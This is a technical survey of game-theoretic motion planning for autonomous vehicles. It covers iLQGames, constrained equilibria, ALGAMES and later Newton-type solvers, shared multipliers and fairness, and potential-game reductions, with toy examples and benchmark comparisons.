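*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the solution is unique when no player's state cost is negative, each player's cost on its own effort is positive, and the joint system of conditions is invertible.

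Those conditions concern a fixed number of steps. Over an infinite horizon, a linear-quadratic game can have several equilibria, and *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) reports that no general test for uniqueness is known beyond scalar dynamics. The recursion may also fail to converge as the horizon grows. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) gives a random three-player game with two state variables in which the gains oscillate indefinitely, although an equilibrium exists. A planner with a horizon of 5 or 10 seconds still gets a solution in such a game, but its first move could depend on the number of steps in the horizon.

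### One round of iLQGames

Car dynamics are nonlinear, and collision penalties are not quadratic. For a single vehicle, engineers handle this with the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, which solves a sequence of linear-quadratic approximations. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended the method to general-sum games with any number of players. The algorithm needs a starting rule for each player, which can be to do nothing. Each round has five steps.

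1. Roll out. Simulate the true, nonlinear motion under the current rules. The result is a trajectory of states $\hat x(t)$ and controls $\hat u_i(t)$.
2. Linearise. Describe small departures from that trajectory, $\delta x$ and $\delta u_i$, by linear equations: $\dot{\delta x} \approx A(t)\,\delta x + \sum_i B_i(t)\,\delta u_i$.
3. Fit quadratics. Replace each player's running cost by a quadratic function with the same value, slope and curvature at each point of the trajectory.
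4. Solve the linear-quadratic game backwards with the coupled Riccati equations. The solution has the form $u_i = \hat u_i - P_i\,\delta x - \alpha_i$.
5. Take a small step towards it, using $u_i = \hat u_i - P_i\,\delta x - \eta\,\alpha_i$ with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and return to the first step.

The gain $P_i$ corrects for departures from the trajectory, and $\alpha_i$ shifts the trajectory. Only $\alpha_i$ needs to be scaled by $\eta$, because with $\eta = 0$ every player repeats its old controls and no departures arise for $P_i$ to correct. Once the algorithm has converged, every $\alpha_i$ is zero.

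The third step causes trouble near other cars. When two cars are a distance $r$ apart, closer than $d_{\text{prox}}$, the proximity penalty $(d_{\text{prox}} - r)^2$ has curvature 2 along the line between them, but at right angles to that line its curvature is $-2(d_{\text{prox}} - r)/r$, which is negative. Moving sideways around the other car takes the player further away and lowers the penalty at an increasing rate. Negative curvature violates the first uniqueness condition, and in a bad case the approximate game rewards a player for swerving without limit. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues often add a small constant to the curvature. Khakpour and colleagues discard the negative part and keep the exact slope.

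### How far to step

The linear equations are accurate only near the trajectory. If a car travelling straight at 10 metres per second turns by 0.1 radians, the linear model gets its sideways speed almost exactly right. If the car turns by a full radian, the model predicts 10 metres per second both sideways and forwards, while the true speeds are 8.4 and 5.4. A full step ($\eta = 1$) can easily put the cars where the approximation no longer holds, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that the algorithm then often diverges.

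With one vehicle, the usual remedy is a line search, which tries shorter steps until the cost falls. In a game, the players' costs may conflict, and an equilibrium can be worse for every player than the starting point. In the toy example where two cars are 3 metres short of a comfortable spacing, both do better if each gives way by 1.2 metres than at the equilibrium, where each gives way by 1 metre. A solver that started at 1.2 metres and accepted only steps that lowered the costs would reject every step towards the equilibrium.

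Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore used a small fixed step, such as $\eta = 0.01$, which they say typically converges in practice, though they have no guarantee that it will from an arbitrary start. They also suggest shrinking the step until the trajectory changes by less than a set amount. Khakpour and colleagues do use cost to choose the step, accepting one only if the sum of all players' costs does not rise. In the toy example, that search would stall at 1.2 metres, where the sum is lowest.

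A second version of the algorithm removes the linearisation error. In *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics*, Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin (2019) let each player choose its car's acceleration along two fixed axes, then converted that choice into steering and throttle. In these coordinates the dynamics are exactly linear. They tested both versions in an intersection scenario with 324 combinations of initial step size and limit on the change in trajectory. The second version converged much more reliably, and its successful runs averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.87 seconds for the first.

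The new coordinates complicate the costs. The conversion to steering divides by speed, so it fails for a stationary car, and the penalty for departing from a preferred speed has a kink at zero speed. That penalty caused trouble at a roundabout, where cars slow down before entering. It was replaced with a penalty on each car's distance from a point moving along its lane at the preferred speed. The two are not quite equivalent, because the new one also penalises a car that has braked until it catches up. With the new penalty, the average solving time for a four-car roundabout merge fell from 0.42 seconds to 0.28, but in a three-car overtaking game it rose from 0.44 to 0.51. The solver converged more often with the new penalty in both games.

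### What the algorithm has found when it stops

When iLQGames converges, its rules form a global Nash equilibrium of the last linear-quadratic approximation, but they need not form even a local Nash equilibrium of the original game. The approximation treats each player's reaction to a change of state as linear, whereas in the original game the strength of a driver's reaction varies with the situation. This problem does not arise for a single vehicle, because nobody else reacts, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that the single-vehicle method does converge to local minima.

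The algorithm can also fail by stopping at a maximum or saddle point of a player's cost instead of a minimum, because the conditions it solves only require each player's cost to be flat at the solution. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) makes this objection to methods of the iLQGames type when the costs are not convex.

A planner can check a solution after computing it. Khakpour and colleagues held the other vehicles' controls fixed, let each player in turn optimise its own plan, and measured how far its cost fell. They started each search from the solution and from two altered copies of it, and they report that their solutions are approximate equilibria. But freezing the others' controls makes this an open-loop test. In the two-step game above, a player facing frozen opponents could cut its cost by 3%, although the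 rules are an exact feedback equilibrium. A small reduction is reassuring, but a reduction of a few percent does not show that a feedback solver has failed.

### A hallway, an intersection and a robot

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied convergence in a game where three people want to swap places in a hallway 1.5 metres wide, with a penalty for coming within 1 metre of one another. The game has 12 state variables and lasts 10 seconds. They ran the algorithm for 100 iterations from each of 500 random sets of initial plans. Six runs did not converge, and they replaced those with new samples. Nearly all the solutions fell into three clusters, each a plausible way of passing in which one or more people accepted a slightly higher cost to make room. Since only the initial plans differed between runs, two cars solving the same game can reach solutions in different clusters.

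Five solutions belonged to no cluster, and in these the players came within half a metre of each other. The algorithm converged in all five cases, so convergence did not rule out a bad plan. A 1% rate of such results would be unacceptable for a car that replans several times a second. But the car would normally start from its previous plan, which should be a much better initial guess than a random one.

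In the computed plans for the intersection game, both cars help avoid a collision. One moves towards the centre of its lane, then swerves slightly to leave room for the pedestrian. The other turns in front of it, slows to let the pedestrian cross, and swings wide. Starting from rules that did nothing, the solver took under 8 milliseconds per round on one thread of a 2017 laptop, so it had time for roughly thirty rounds in its quarter of a second. Thirty steps of 1% would cover only about a quarter of the distance to the solution of a linear-quadratic game, so this run presumably took larger steps or stopped on a loose convergence test.

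The trial with the TurtleBot and two walking people tested repeated solving. Each solve started from the previous solution and took less than 50 milliseconds, and the robot replanned every 250 milliseconds. The conditions were favourable because a motion-capture system supplied everyone's position. The robot's model assumed that people walk at constant speed and choose only their direction, so it could not represent somebody stopping.

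iLQGames is attractive mainly for its speed, although *PDO-Split* (2026) reports that the Newton-type solver ALGAMES has since beaten it on merging and intersection benchmarks. The computation per round grows with the cube of the number of players times the cube of the number of state variables. Each extra car adds to both, so doubling the number of cars multiplies the computation by about 64. This growth is much slower than that of a grid, but it still limits what a car can do in real time. In *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026), Zhang and Tsiotras write that controlling more than four agents in a dynamic task remains elusive.

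### Hard constraints and reactions to reactions

The five bad hallway solutions were possible because iLQGames only penalises closeness. To combine hard constraints with feedback rules, Laine and colleagues defined a generalized feedback Nash equilibrium, in which the players' controls at every step form a generalized Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. A player's future cost is infinite in any state from which the player cannot satisfy its constraints.

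Computing this equilibrium requires derivatives of increasingly high order. To choose a control at step $t$, player 1 needs the slopes of the other players' rules at step $t+1$, which describe how they will respond. The solver finds these slopes by differentiating the conditions that define the rules. Those conditions already contain the slopes of the rules at step $t+2$, so differentiating them produces second derivatives. The second derivatives at $t+2$ depend on third derivatives at $t+3$, and so on to the end of the game. A game with 100 steps would need derivatives of around the hundredth order.

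Laine and colleagues cut the chain by ignoring the curvature of all later rules. The result, which they call a generalized feedback quasi-Nash equilibrium, is the true equilibrium if the dynamics and constraints are linear and the costs are convex and quadratic. Otherwise, errors from each step accumulate as the computation works backwards. Their bound on the error in a rule's slope is proportional to the number of players times the number of remaining steps. With three players and 100 steps, that factor is 297 at the start of the game. They expect the approximate and true trajectories to differ considerably in general, but believe it is impractical to compute anything closer to the true equilibrium.

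iLQGames uses the same approximation. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (2024) credits Laine and colleagues with showing that the points to which such methods converge approximately satisfy the first-order conditions for a feedback equilibrium. The 2024 paper does not prove that the methods converge when the game is not linear-quadratic.

The solver of Laine and colleagues also solves a sequence of linear-quadratic games, but with constraints. For each game, it starts with a guess of which constraints will bind, treats those as equalities and solves the game. If the solution would break another constraint, the solver adds it to the set, and it drops a constraint whose multiplier has the wrong sign. To choose a step size, it measures how far the trajectory is from satisfying the equilibrium conditions and searches for a step that reduces this error.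 This avoids the difficulty with an ordinary line search because the players' costs can rise or fall. But because of the missing curvature, the step direction does not always reduce the error, so the solver can fail.

The method was tested on a lane change with three cars. Car 1 is in the right lane, coming up behind the slower car 3, and must end in the left lane. Car 2 is in the left lane, 10 units behind car 1 and going 50% faster. Car 1's constraint is to keep clear of car 3, and car 2's is to keep clear of car 1, so if car 1 moves over early, car 2 has to make room.

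Laine and colleagues solved the game twice. In one version, car 1's cost includes only its own effort, lane position and speed. In the other, it also includes five times car 2's cost. Car 2 starts in the centre of its lane at its preferred speed, so its cost would be zero if it were alone, and any cost it has comes from making room for car 1. The politeness term therefore acts like the courtesy term of Sun and colleagues with an empty road as the baseline. If car 2 has to brake, car 1's cost rises too, which gives car 1 a reason to move over later or choose a larger gap. Car 2 also takes car 1's politeness into account, because its rule is a best reply to car 1's.

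The polite version took four rounds, and the error fell from 96 after the first to about 0.00002 after the last. In the first two rounds, the search for the binding constraints cycled, dropping a constraint and adding it back, and the solver continued with the result it had. The only safety distance that binds in the final solution is between cars 1 and 2 at the last step, where car 2 is as close to car 1 as allowed.

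The whole computation took 5.14 seconds, assuming the unlabelled times are in seconds. That is about twenty times longer than iLQGames needed for the intersection, although the two games differ in length and the programs were not equally well optimised. The 17 linear-quadratic games account for only 0.97 seconds, and evaluating the functions that define the game took the other 4.17. Laine and colleagues leave a faster implementation to future work.

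## Collision constraints and Newton-type solvers

Laine and colleagues' method took about five seconds to compute one lane change with both hard constraints and feedback rules. Planners that have to run on a moving car usually keep the hard constraints but drop the feedback rules, so they search for an open-loop equilibrium and replan often.

### Why a penalty is not enough

Return to the two cars that are 1 metre short of a safe spacing. Car 1 gives way by $a$ at a cost of $a^2$, car 2 gives way by $b$ at a cost of $b^2$, and $s = 1 - a - b$ remains. A solver like iLQGames can only discourage the shortfall, by adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}s^2$ to each car's cost. At the equilibrium $2a = \rho s$ and $2b = \rho s$, which gives

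$$s = \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho = 100$ the cars end up 1 centimetre too close, and no finite weight removes this error completely. Very large weights make the equations ill-conditioned, so solvers become slow or unreliable. With $\rho = 1000$, the equations are about a thousand times steeper in the direction where both cars increase how far they give way than in the direction where one increases it and the other reduces it.

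A centimetre hardly matters, and an engineer can allow for it by starting the penalty further out. But the size of the shortfall depends on everything else in the cost function. A driver in a hurry, with a large weight on speed, will accept coming closer, so a penalty that keeps calm drivers apart may fail with hurried ones. A hard constraint removes this dependence. If the circles that Le Cleac'h and colleagues draw around the cars have radius $r$, the no-overlap rule at every time step is

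$$(2r)^2 - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert^2 \le 0$$

with a similar condition for the edges of the road. No preference for speed can then buy an overlap. The drawback is that the constrained problem has no solution at all if every plan leads to a collision, whereas the penalised problem still has a least bad plan.

### Every split is an equilibrium

With a hard constraint, the two cars must satisfy $a + b \ge 1$, and they minimize only $a^2$ and $b^2$, respectively. Suppose car 2 plans to give way by 0.3. Car 1 then has to give way by at least 0.7, and its best reply is exactly 0.7 because $a^2$ increases with $a$. Car 2's best reply to 0.7 is 0.3. The same reasoning works for any two contributions that add up to 1, so every such split is a generalized Nash equilibrium.

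Le Cleac'h and colleagues found a continuous family of equilibria in a traffic game where three cars were all trying to drive in the centre of the road. They computed one equilibrium, with 17 binding collision constraints, and perturbed it to find others nearby. The family had 17 independent directions of change, but two accounted for most of the variation. Moving along either of these two favoured one car at the expense of the others.

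A solver can use Lagrange multipliers to pick one member of the family. A player's multiplier measures how fast its cost would fall if the constraint loosened slightly. In the two-car game it is $2a$ for car 1 and $2b$ for car 2, so at the 0.7 and 0.3 split the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.6. Requiring both cars to have the same multiplier $\lambda$ gives $2a = 2b$, so each car gives way by one half. J. B. Rosen introduced this idea in 1965, and mathematicians call the result a normalized or variational equilibrium.

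Cars with equal multipliers can still give way by different amounts. If car 2's cost is $3b^2$, the conditions become $2a = \lambda$ and $6b = \lambda$, so car 1 gives way by 3/4 and car 2 by 1/4. Every other split is still an equilibrium, because tripling a car's cost does not change which of its options minimizes that cost.

Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, consider two electric vehicles that share one unit of charging capacity. With equal multipliers, each vehicle gets half. When they triple one vehicle's cost, its share rises to 0.66, although the set of equilibria, in which its share ranges from 0.18 to 0.82, stays the same. Engineers often defend the shared multiplier as fair because every player faces the same price for the constraint, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues also interpret it this way. Hall and colleagues object that equal prices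 are meaningful only if a unit of cost means the same for every player.

The objection is fairly strong for cars. Multiplying all the weights in another driver's cost function by three doesn't change that driver's best response to any given traffic, so a planner can't infer the right scale by watching how the driver responds. The programmer has to choose the scale, and with a shared constraint multiplier that choice affects who gives way.

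Hall and colleagues suggest choosing the equilibrium with an explicit fairness rule instead. One of their candidates, the Nash bargaining rule, maximises the product of the players' savings relative to a benchmark. If the benchmark is that both cars give way by the full metre, the rule maximises $(1-a^2)(1-b^2)$ in the original game and $(1-a^2)(3-3b^2)$ when car 2's cost is three times as high. The factor of 3 does not change where the maximum is, so each car gives way by half a metre in both games. But the rule is harder to compute, and someone still has to choose the benchmark.

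When each player's cost depends only on its own motion, the shared multiplier gives the split with the lowest total cost. In the second game that total is 0.75, compared with 1 for an equal split. A single optimisation can find this split, and the methods in the next section build on that fact.

Most solvers use the shared multiplier without comment, although it can give odd results. *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (Pustilnik, Loquercio and Borrelli, 2025) describes a race on two lanes. Car 1 is alone in its lane. Car 3 is ahead of car 2 in the other lane and wants to help car 1 win, so it should hold car 2 back. In the equilibrium with a shared multiplier, car 3 instead drives forward and lets car 2 follow. The constraint that car 2 may not pass through car 3 applies to both cars, so car 3 takes car 2's advance as given and moves out of its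 way. Staying put is also an equilibrium, and a better one for car 3.

Pustilnik and colleagues scale one car's multipliers by a factor $\alpha$, which they interpret as aggressiveness because a car with small multipliers bears less of the burden of avoiding a collision. In simulated two-second races, a faster car trying to overtake succeeded 43% of the time with equal multipliers and 54% of the time when it planned with a factor of 0.05. The study used 100 simulations, so chance could account for much of that difference. They note that a real car would have to estimate its opponent's aggressiveness to avoid crashing. In the 2025 paper *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, the multipliers represent each player's responsibility for the constraint, which seems to me a better description for road traffic than aggressiveness.

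### Turning the game into a system of equations

ALGAMES, the solver that Le Cleac'h and colleagues built, works on the KKT conditions, the first-order conditions that a constrained optimum must satisfy. For one player they require that the slope of the cost and the slope of the constraint, weighted by the multiplier, cancel out. The constraint must also hold, and the multiplier cannot be negative and must be zero if the constraint has room to spare. ALGAMES stacks one set per player. In the two-car game, with a shared multiplier and a binding constraint, the stack is

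$$2a - \lambda = 0, \qquad 2b - \lambda = 0, \qquad 1 - a - b = 0$$

and its solution is $a = b = \tfrac12$ and $\lambda = 1$. The minimisations have disappeared, and what remains is a search for the root of a system of equations.

In a driving game the unknowns are every car's states and controls at every time step, plus multipliers that tie each player's plan to the equations of motion. For three cars and 40 time steps that makes about 2,100 numbers. Call this list $y$ and the errors in the equations $G(y)$. Newton's method treats the equations as linear near the current guess, with a matrix of slopes $H$, and solves

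$$H\,\delta y = -G(y)$$

for a step $\delta y$. Like the solver of Laine and colleagues, ALGAMES then shortens the step until the errors fall. The work per step grows with the cube of the number of players.

Newton's method handles equations, but collision constraints are inequalities, and the solver does not know in advance which of them will bind. ALGAMES therefore uses an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a penalty. The solver finds an equilibrium with the current multiplier $\lambda$ and penalty weight $\rho$, measures the remaining violation $C$ of each constraint, and updates

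$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \rho\, C), \qquad \rho \leftarrow 10\rho$$

A collision constraint can push cars apart but never pull them together, so its multiplier cannot go below zero. The rounds for the two-car game, with the starting weight of 1 that Le Cleac'h and colleagues use, are as follows.

| Round | Penalty weight $\rho$ | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Each car gives way by | Shortfall left |
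|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.955 | 0.4998 | 0.00045 |

With a penalty alone, the solver would need a weight above 2,000 to get as close. The multiplier enforces the constraint in place of the penalty, so the weight can stay moderate.

The two cars' multipliers for the same constraint start equal and go through the same updates, so they stay equal. If ALGAMES converges, it therefore reaches the shared-multiplier equilibrium. Sharing the multiplier also keeps the equations solvable, because separate multipliers would add two unknowns but only one equation for each binding collision constraint.

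### How fast and how reliable

Le Cleac'h and colleagues compared ALGAMES with iLQGames on a ramp merge and on an intersection with a pedestrian. Both solvers planned 5 seconds ahead and stopped once the constraint violations fell below 0.001. The table shows the mean solve time and standard deviation over 100 runs.

| Scene | Players | ALGAMES | iLQGames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 ± 10 ms | 104 ± 23 ms |
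| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 ± 14 ms | 197 ± 15 ms |
| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 ± 251 ms | 705 ± 209 ms |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 ± 11 ms | 752 ± 168 ms |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 ± 22 ms | 362 ± 93 ms |
| Intersection | 4 | 509 ± 33 ms | 1,905 ± 498 ms |

ALGAMES was faster in five of the six cases. In the four-car merge, iLQGames was faster by 155 milliseconds, which is too large a gap to be chance with 100 runs each. ALGAMES became almost ten times slower when the merge went from three cars to four. Cubic growth in the number of cars would account for a factor of about 2.4, so the solver must also have needed many more steps.

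The intersection results partly reflect how hard iLQGames is to tune. With two and four players, it stalled before meeting the constraints at a penalty weight of 100, so Le Cleac'h and colleagues raised the weight to 1,000, which slowed it down. With three players the lower weight was enough, and iLQGames took half as long as with two. The researchers also saw iLQGames oscillate without converging in several runs. ALGAMES used the same settings throughout, which is an advantage for a car that cannot retune its planner at each junction. However, iLQGames computes feedback rules and ALGAMES does not.

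A larger study ran the three-car merge 1,000 times, randomly changing the cars' starting positions by up to 1 metre, their speeds by up to 3% and their headings by up to 2.5 degrees. ALGAMES converged in 99.5% of the runs and took less than 0.2 seconds in 96% of them. iLQGames was just as reliable, with three failures to ALGAMES's five, but it took 350 milliseconds on average instead of 110. These reliability figures cover only small variations on a single scene, and a later comparison with more varied merges found iLQGames far less reliable.

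The five failures had a common cause. ALGAMES starts from a guess in which no car steers, brakes or accelerates, so in that guess a fast car behind a slow one drives through it. The solver then has to separate the overlapping trajectories. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suspect that the road edges make this harder, because the first steps towards separating the cars would push one of them off the road. They suggest starting from several random guesses in parallel, or rejecting guesses in which the cars are badly entangled.

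### Fourteen milliseconds on average

Le Cleac'h and colleagues also simulated continual replanning in the three-car merge, using a 40-step plan covering 3 seconds and adding some noise to the cars' motion. An update took 14 milliseconds on average, or 69 updates per second, but the standard deviation was 72 milliseconds.

Solve times cannot be negative, so a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds around a mean of 14 implies that a few updates were very slow. The mean of the squared times is $14^2 + 72^2 = 5380$. If no update took longer than $M$ milliseconds, this mean could be at most $14M$, so at least one update took 384 milliseconds or more. In that time a car moving at 10 metres per second covers 3.8 metres, nearly the whole gap between bumpers in the merge at the start of this report.

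A real-time system has to deliver each plan by a deadline, even if its average update is fast. The mean update time implies that at most 14% of updates took 100 milliseconds or longer. A car that misses a deadline can keep following its previous plan, but that plan is based on old information. I expect slow updates to be most common when the set of binding constraints changes, which happens when cars come close to each other. A usable planner therefore needs a time limit, a fallback plan and a record of its slowest solves.

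Frequent updates did help with one kind of modelling error. In a simulated intersection, Le Cleac'h and colleagues made a car greatly overestimate the speed of a pedestrian, who walked in a straight line without reacting to anyone. The car first planned to cross just behind the pedestrian at a steady speed. As it came closer and saw the pedestrian still in its lane, its new plans slowed it sharply and moved it to the right, although it never corrected its estimate of the pedestrian's speed.

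### Leaving out the constraints that do not bind

The number of collision constraints grows quickly with the number of cars. Eight cars form 28 pairs, so with two circles per car and 20 time steps they have 2,240 collision constraints. Most don't bind, because most pairs are usually far apart. In *Residual Descent Differential Dynamic Game (RD3G)*, Zhang and Tsiotras (2024) keep multipliers only for the constraints that bind or that the current guess violates. For the others, they add a barrier to the cost, a term that rises steeply as a car approaches the limit.

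RD3G solved three-car merges in 29 milliseconds on average, compared with 95 for ALGAMES and 505 for iLQGames. With eight cars, RD3G averaged 430 milliseconds and ALGAMES 1,833, while iLQGames did not converge. These averages cover only the runs that converged. When the starting positions and speeds in the three-car merge were chosen at random instead of close to one scene, RD3G converged in 91% of runs and iLQGames in 37%. Zhang and Tsiotras also ran RD3G on a 1:28-scale car. It updated the controls 29 times per second, and the car overtook another.

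Other groups have focused on reliability. PATH, a general-purpose solver for problems that mix equations with conditions like those on the multipliers, is the standard tool, but *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) describes it as too slow for frequent replanning. The solver in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (2022) succeeded more often than ALGAMES in head-to-head car racing. Zhu and Borrelli (2024) report in a paper of the same title that a version of the solver also succeeded more often than PATH.

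### When the solver finds the worst plan

Like iLQGames, all these solvers can stop at a maximum of a player's cost instead of a minimum. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle and its cost is $(1-y^2)^2$, where $y$ is its sideways offset in metres. The cost is lowest 1 metre to the left or right, but its slope is also zero at $y = 0$, where the car hits the vehicle. Starting from $y = 0.3$, Newton's method moves to $-0.07$, then to $0.001$, and converges to the collision course. In a game, it can also converge to a saddle point, where the cost is lowest in some directions and highest in others. Di and Lamperski pointed out in 2020 that one must still check, for each player, that a solution of the first-order conditions is a minimum.

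In September 2026 Zhang and Tsiotras published a solver that makes this check cheaply, to their knowledge the first to do so for games with constraints. It takes one car at a time and holds the other cars' plans fixed. Let $H_i$ be the matrix of curvatures for car $i$, and let $A_i$ contain the slopes of its equations of motion and binding constraints. The solver builds the matrix

$$K_i = \begin{bmatrix} H_i & A_i^{\top} \\ A_i & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

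If the car has $d$ decision variables and $t$ constraints, its plan is a strict local minimum when $K_i$ has $d$ positive eigenvalues, $t$ negative ones and none equal to zero. Computing eigenvalues takes too long, so the solver factors $K_i$ into triangular matrices and a diagonal one. The diagonal entries, called pivots, include the same number of positive, negative and zero values as the eigenvalues.

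In the swerving example, the curvature at $y = 0$ is $-4$. With one variable and no binding constraint, this is the only pivot. It should be positive, so the plan fails. At $y = 1$ the curvature is 8, so the plan passes. If walls on both sides forced the car to stay at $y = 0$, the matrix would have the entries $-4$, 1, 1 and 0. Its pivots would be $-4$ and $\tfrac14$, one negative and one positive as required, so the plan would pass. The negative curvature would do no harm because the car could not move in that direction.

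The solver also uses the check to avoid bad points. When a car fails the check, the solver adds a number $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal of $H_i$ before computing the Newton step. In the example, the first step from $y = 0.3$ with $\varepsilon = 5$ leads to 0.83. The curvature there is positive, so ordinary Newton steps then lead to 1.08, 1.01 and finally 1. Zhang and Tsiotras search for a value of $\varepsilon$ close to the smallest that works, because a large value outweighs the real curvature and makes the steps small, which slows progress. Near a true equilibrium that meets the usual regularity conditions, the solver stops adding $\varepsilon$.

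Zhang and Tsiotras's proof that the correction repels saddle points covers only games in which the cars affect one another weakly. Game-theoretic planning matters most when the cars affect one another strongly, as in dense merges, so the evidence for those cases has to come from tests. They ran 100 random merges and 100 random intersections for each number of cars. Without the correction, the solver often converged to points that failed the check, and this happened more often with more cars. With the correction, a significantly larger share passed, but many runs from a single starting guess still failed in the merging games. When they allowed up to ten random starting guesses and kept the first certified solution, they found one in every game with two to seven cars and in 98% of the games with eight.

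Restarts improve reliability, but ten attempts take up to ten times as long as one unless the car runs them in parallel. The correction itself slowed the solver modestly in the merges and almost not at all at the intersection, and the solver remained much faster than ALGAMES and iLQGames in both. On a track with four miniature race cars, it typically produced a plan in under 130 milliseconds, while simpler controllers running 100 times per second followed the planned paths. The cars overtook and drove side by side without colliding.

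The certificate covers only local equilibria, so a plan to merge behind another car can pass even if merging ahead would be much better.

A second solver from the same month, by Zhang and Tsiotras, instead factors the symmetric part of the whole game's curvature matrix and makes every negative pivot positive. This version converged slightly less often but produced more certified solutions, and it ran more than four times as fast as earlier Newton solvers. It planned for six miniature race cars in 120 milliseconds on average.

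On those six cars, Zhang and Tsiotras ran two solvers side by side, one starting from a guess with no steering or acceleration and the other from a simulated drive along the track that ignored the other cars. They did not start each solve from the previous plan, as is common for a single vehicle, because they found that the solver may then keep planning a path through a closing gap and never find the way around.

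## Reducing the game to single-vehicle problems

In the two-car game with a hard constraint, an ordinary optimiser can minimise $a^2 + b^2$ subject to $a + b \ge 1$ and find the same even split as ALGAMES. Several planners use similar shortcuts. Some combine all the cars' costs into one function, which a single-vehicle solver can minimise. Others keep the costs separate and have the cars take turns planning.

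### One cost function for all the cars

Go back to the version with penalties, where $s = 1 - a - b$ remains and the costs are $J_1 = a^2 + s^2$ and $J_2 = b^2 + s^2$. Define a third function,

$$\Phi = a^2 + b^2 + s^2$$

If car 1 changes $a$ while car 2 keeps to its plan, $b^2$ stays the same, so $J_1$ and $\Phi$ change by the same amount, and the same holds for car 2. At the minimum of $\Phi$, neither car can lower $\Phi$ alone, so neither can lower its own cost alone, and the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. Setting the slopes of $\Phi$ to zero gives $a = s$ and $b = s$, so $a = b = 1/3$, which matches the earlier open-loop answer.

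A game with such a function is a potential game, and the function is its potential. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory in 1996. The potential differs from the cars' total cost, $J_1 + J_2$, which counts the shortfall twice. Minimising the total would make each car contribute 2/5 and reduce each car's cost from 0.22 to 0.20, but either car could then lower its own cost by contributing less. Minimising $\Phi$ therefore does not assume that drivers cooperate.

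As Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr (2021), in *Potential iLQR*, prove, a traffic game has a potential if each car's motion depends only on its own controls and the costs have this form:

$$J_i = C_i(x_i, u_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} C_{ij}(x_i, x_j), \qquad C_{ij} = C_{ji}$$

$C_i$ is the cost for car $i$'s own aims, such as its lane, speed and effort. $C_{ij}$ is car $i$'s cost for being close to car $j$, and it must equal car $j$'s cost for being close to car $i$. The potential is the sum of every car's own costs and one proximity cost for each pair. With three cars, it includes the term for cars 2 and 3, but car 1 cannot affect that term, so the argument above still holds. In the merging game from the first section, the two drivers may differ in preferred speed and in how much they mind braking, as long as they share the weight $w_{\text{prox}}$.

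With one function to minimise, the planner can also use a line search again. When the cars move from 1.2 metres each to the equilibrium at 1 metre each, both their costs rise, but $\Phi$ falls from 0.36 to 0.33 in the rescaled game, so the search accepts the step. A local minimum of $\Phi$ is also a local minimum of each car's own cost, which removes much of the saddle-point problem.

### What the shared function leaves out

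For smooth costs, the condition comes down to one comparison. The effect of car 2's move on car 1's incentive has to equal the effect of car 1's move on car 2's incentive:

$$\frac{\partial^2 J_1}{\partial a\,\partial b} = \frac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial a\,\partial b}$$

Both sides equal 2 in the toy game. If car 2 is instead a racing driver who benefits from squeezing car 1, with cost $b^2 - \tfrac12 s^2$, its side becomes $-1$, and no shared function can represent both cars. Some competitive terms do not cause this problem. A reward proportional to a car's lead over its rival depends on the rival's position, but the car does not control that position directly, so the reward works like one for the car's own progress.

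Unequal concern also breaks the condition, but rescaling the costs often repairs it. If car 2's cost is $b^2 + 10s^2$, the two sides of the condition are 2 and 20. Rescaling a cost doesn't change the best replies, so the planner can multiply car 1's cost by 10. The potential is then $10a^2 + b^2 + 10s^2$, and its minimum is at $a = 1/12$ and $b = 10/12$, the same open-loop equilibrium as in the direct calculation. Rescaling works for any number of cars if each driver is more or less cautious towards everybody by the same factor. It can fail when three drivers' concerns differ from pair to pair, and it always fails when a driver ignores a neighbour entirely. Kavuncu and colleagues leave asymmetric costs as an open problem, but suggest that their solution could still serve as a starting guess for a general solver.

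A planner that wrongly assumes symmetry expects help that the other car does not give. If car 2 is not paying attention and contributes nothing, car 1's best contribution is 1/2. If car 1 instead minimises $\Phi$, it contributes 1/3, which leaves a shortfall of 2/3.

Methods that minimise a potential also cannot represent one driver's influence on another's later choices. Minimising $\Phi$ gives 1/3 whatever the order of moves, but car 1's feedback solution is 1/5 when the cars take turns. Kavuncu and colleagues acknowledge that replanning an open-loop solution may not reproduce a feedback equilibrium, but consider it a valid approximation in many settings. Given the blocking results on the race track, that seems fair for ordinary merges but doubtful for manoeuvres that depend on provoking a reaction.

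### Potential iLQR and its distributed version

Potential iLQR uses the iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iLQR), the single-vehicle method on which iLQGames is based. It applies iLQR to all the cars together, treating them as one system with many control inputs. Each iteration approximates $\Phi$ instead of every player's cost, and solves one Riccati recursion instead of one per player.

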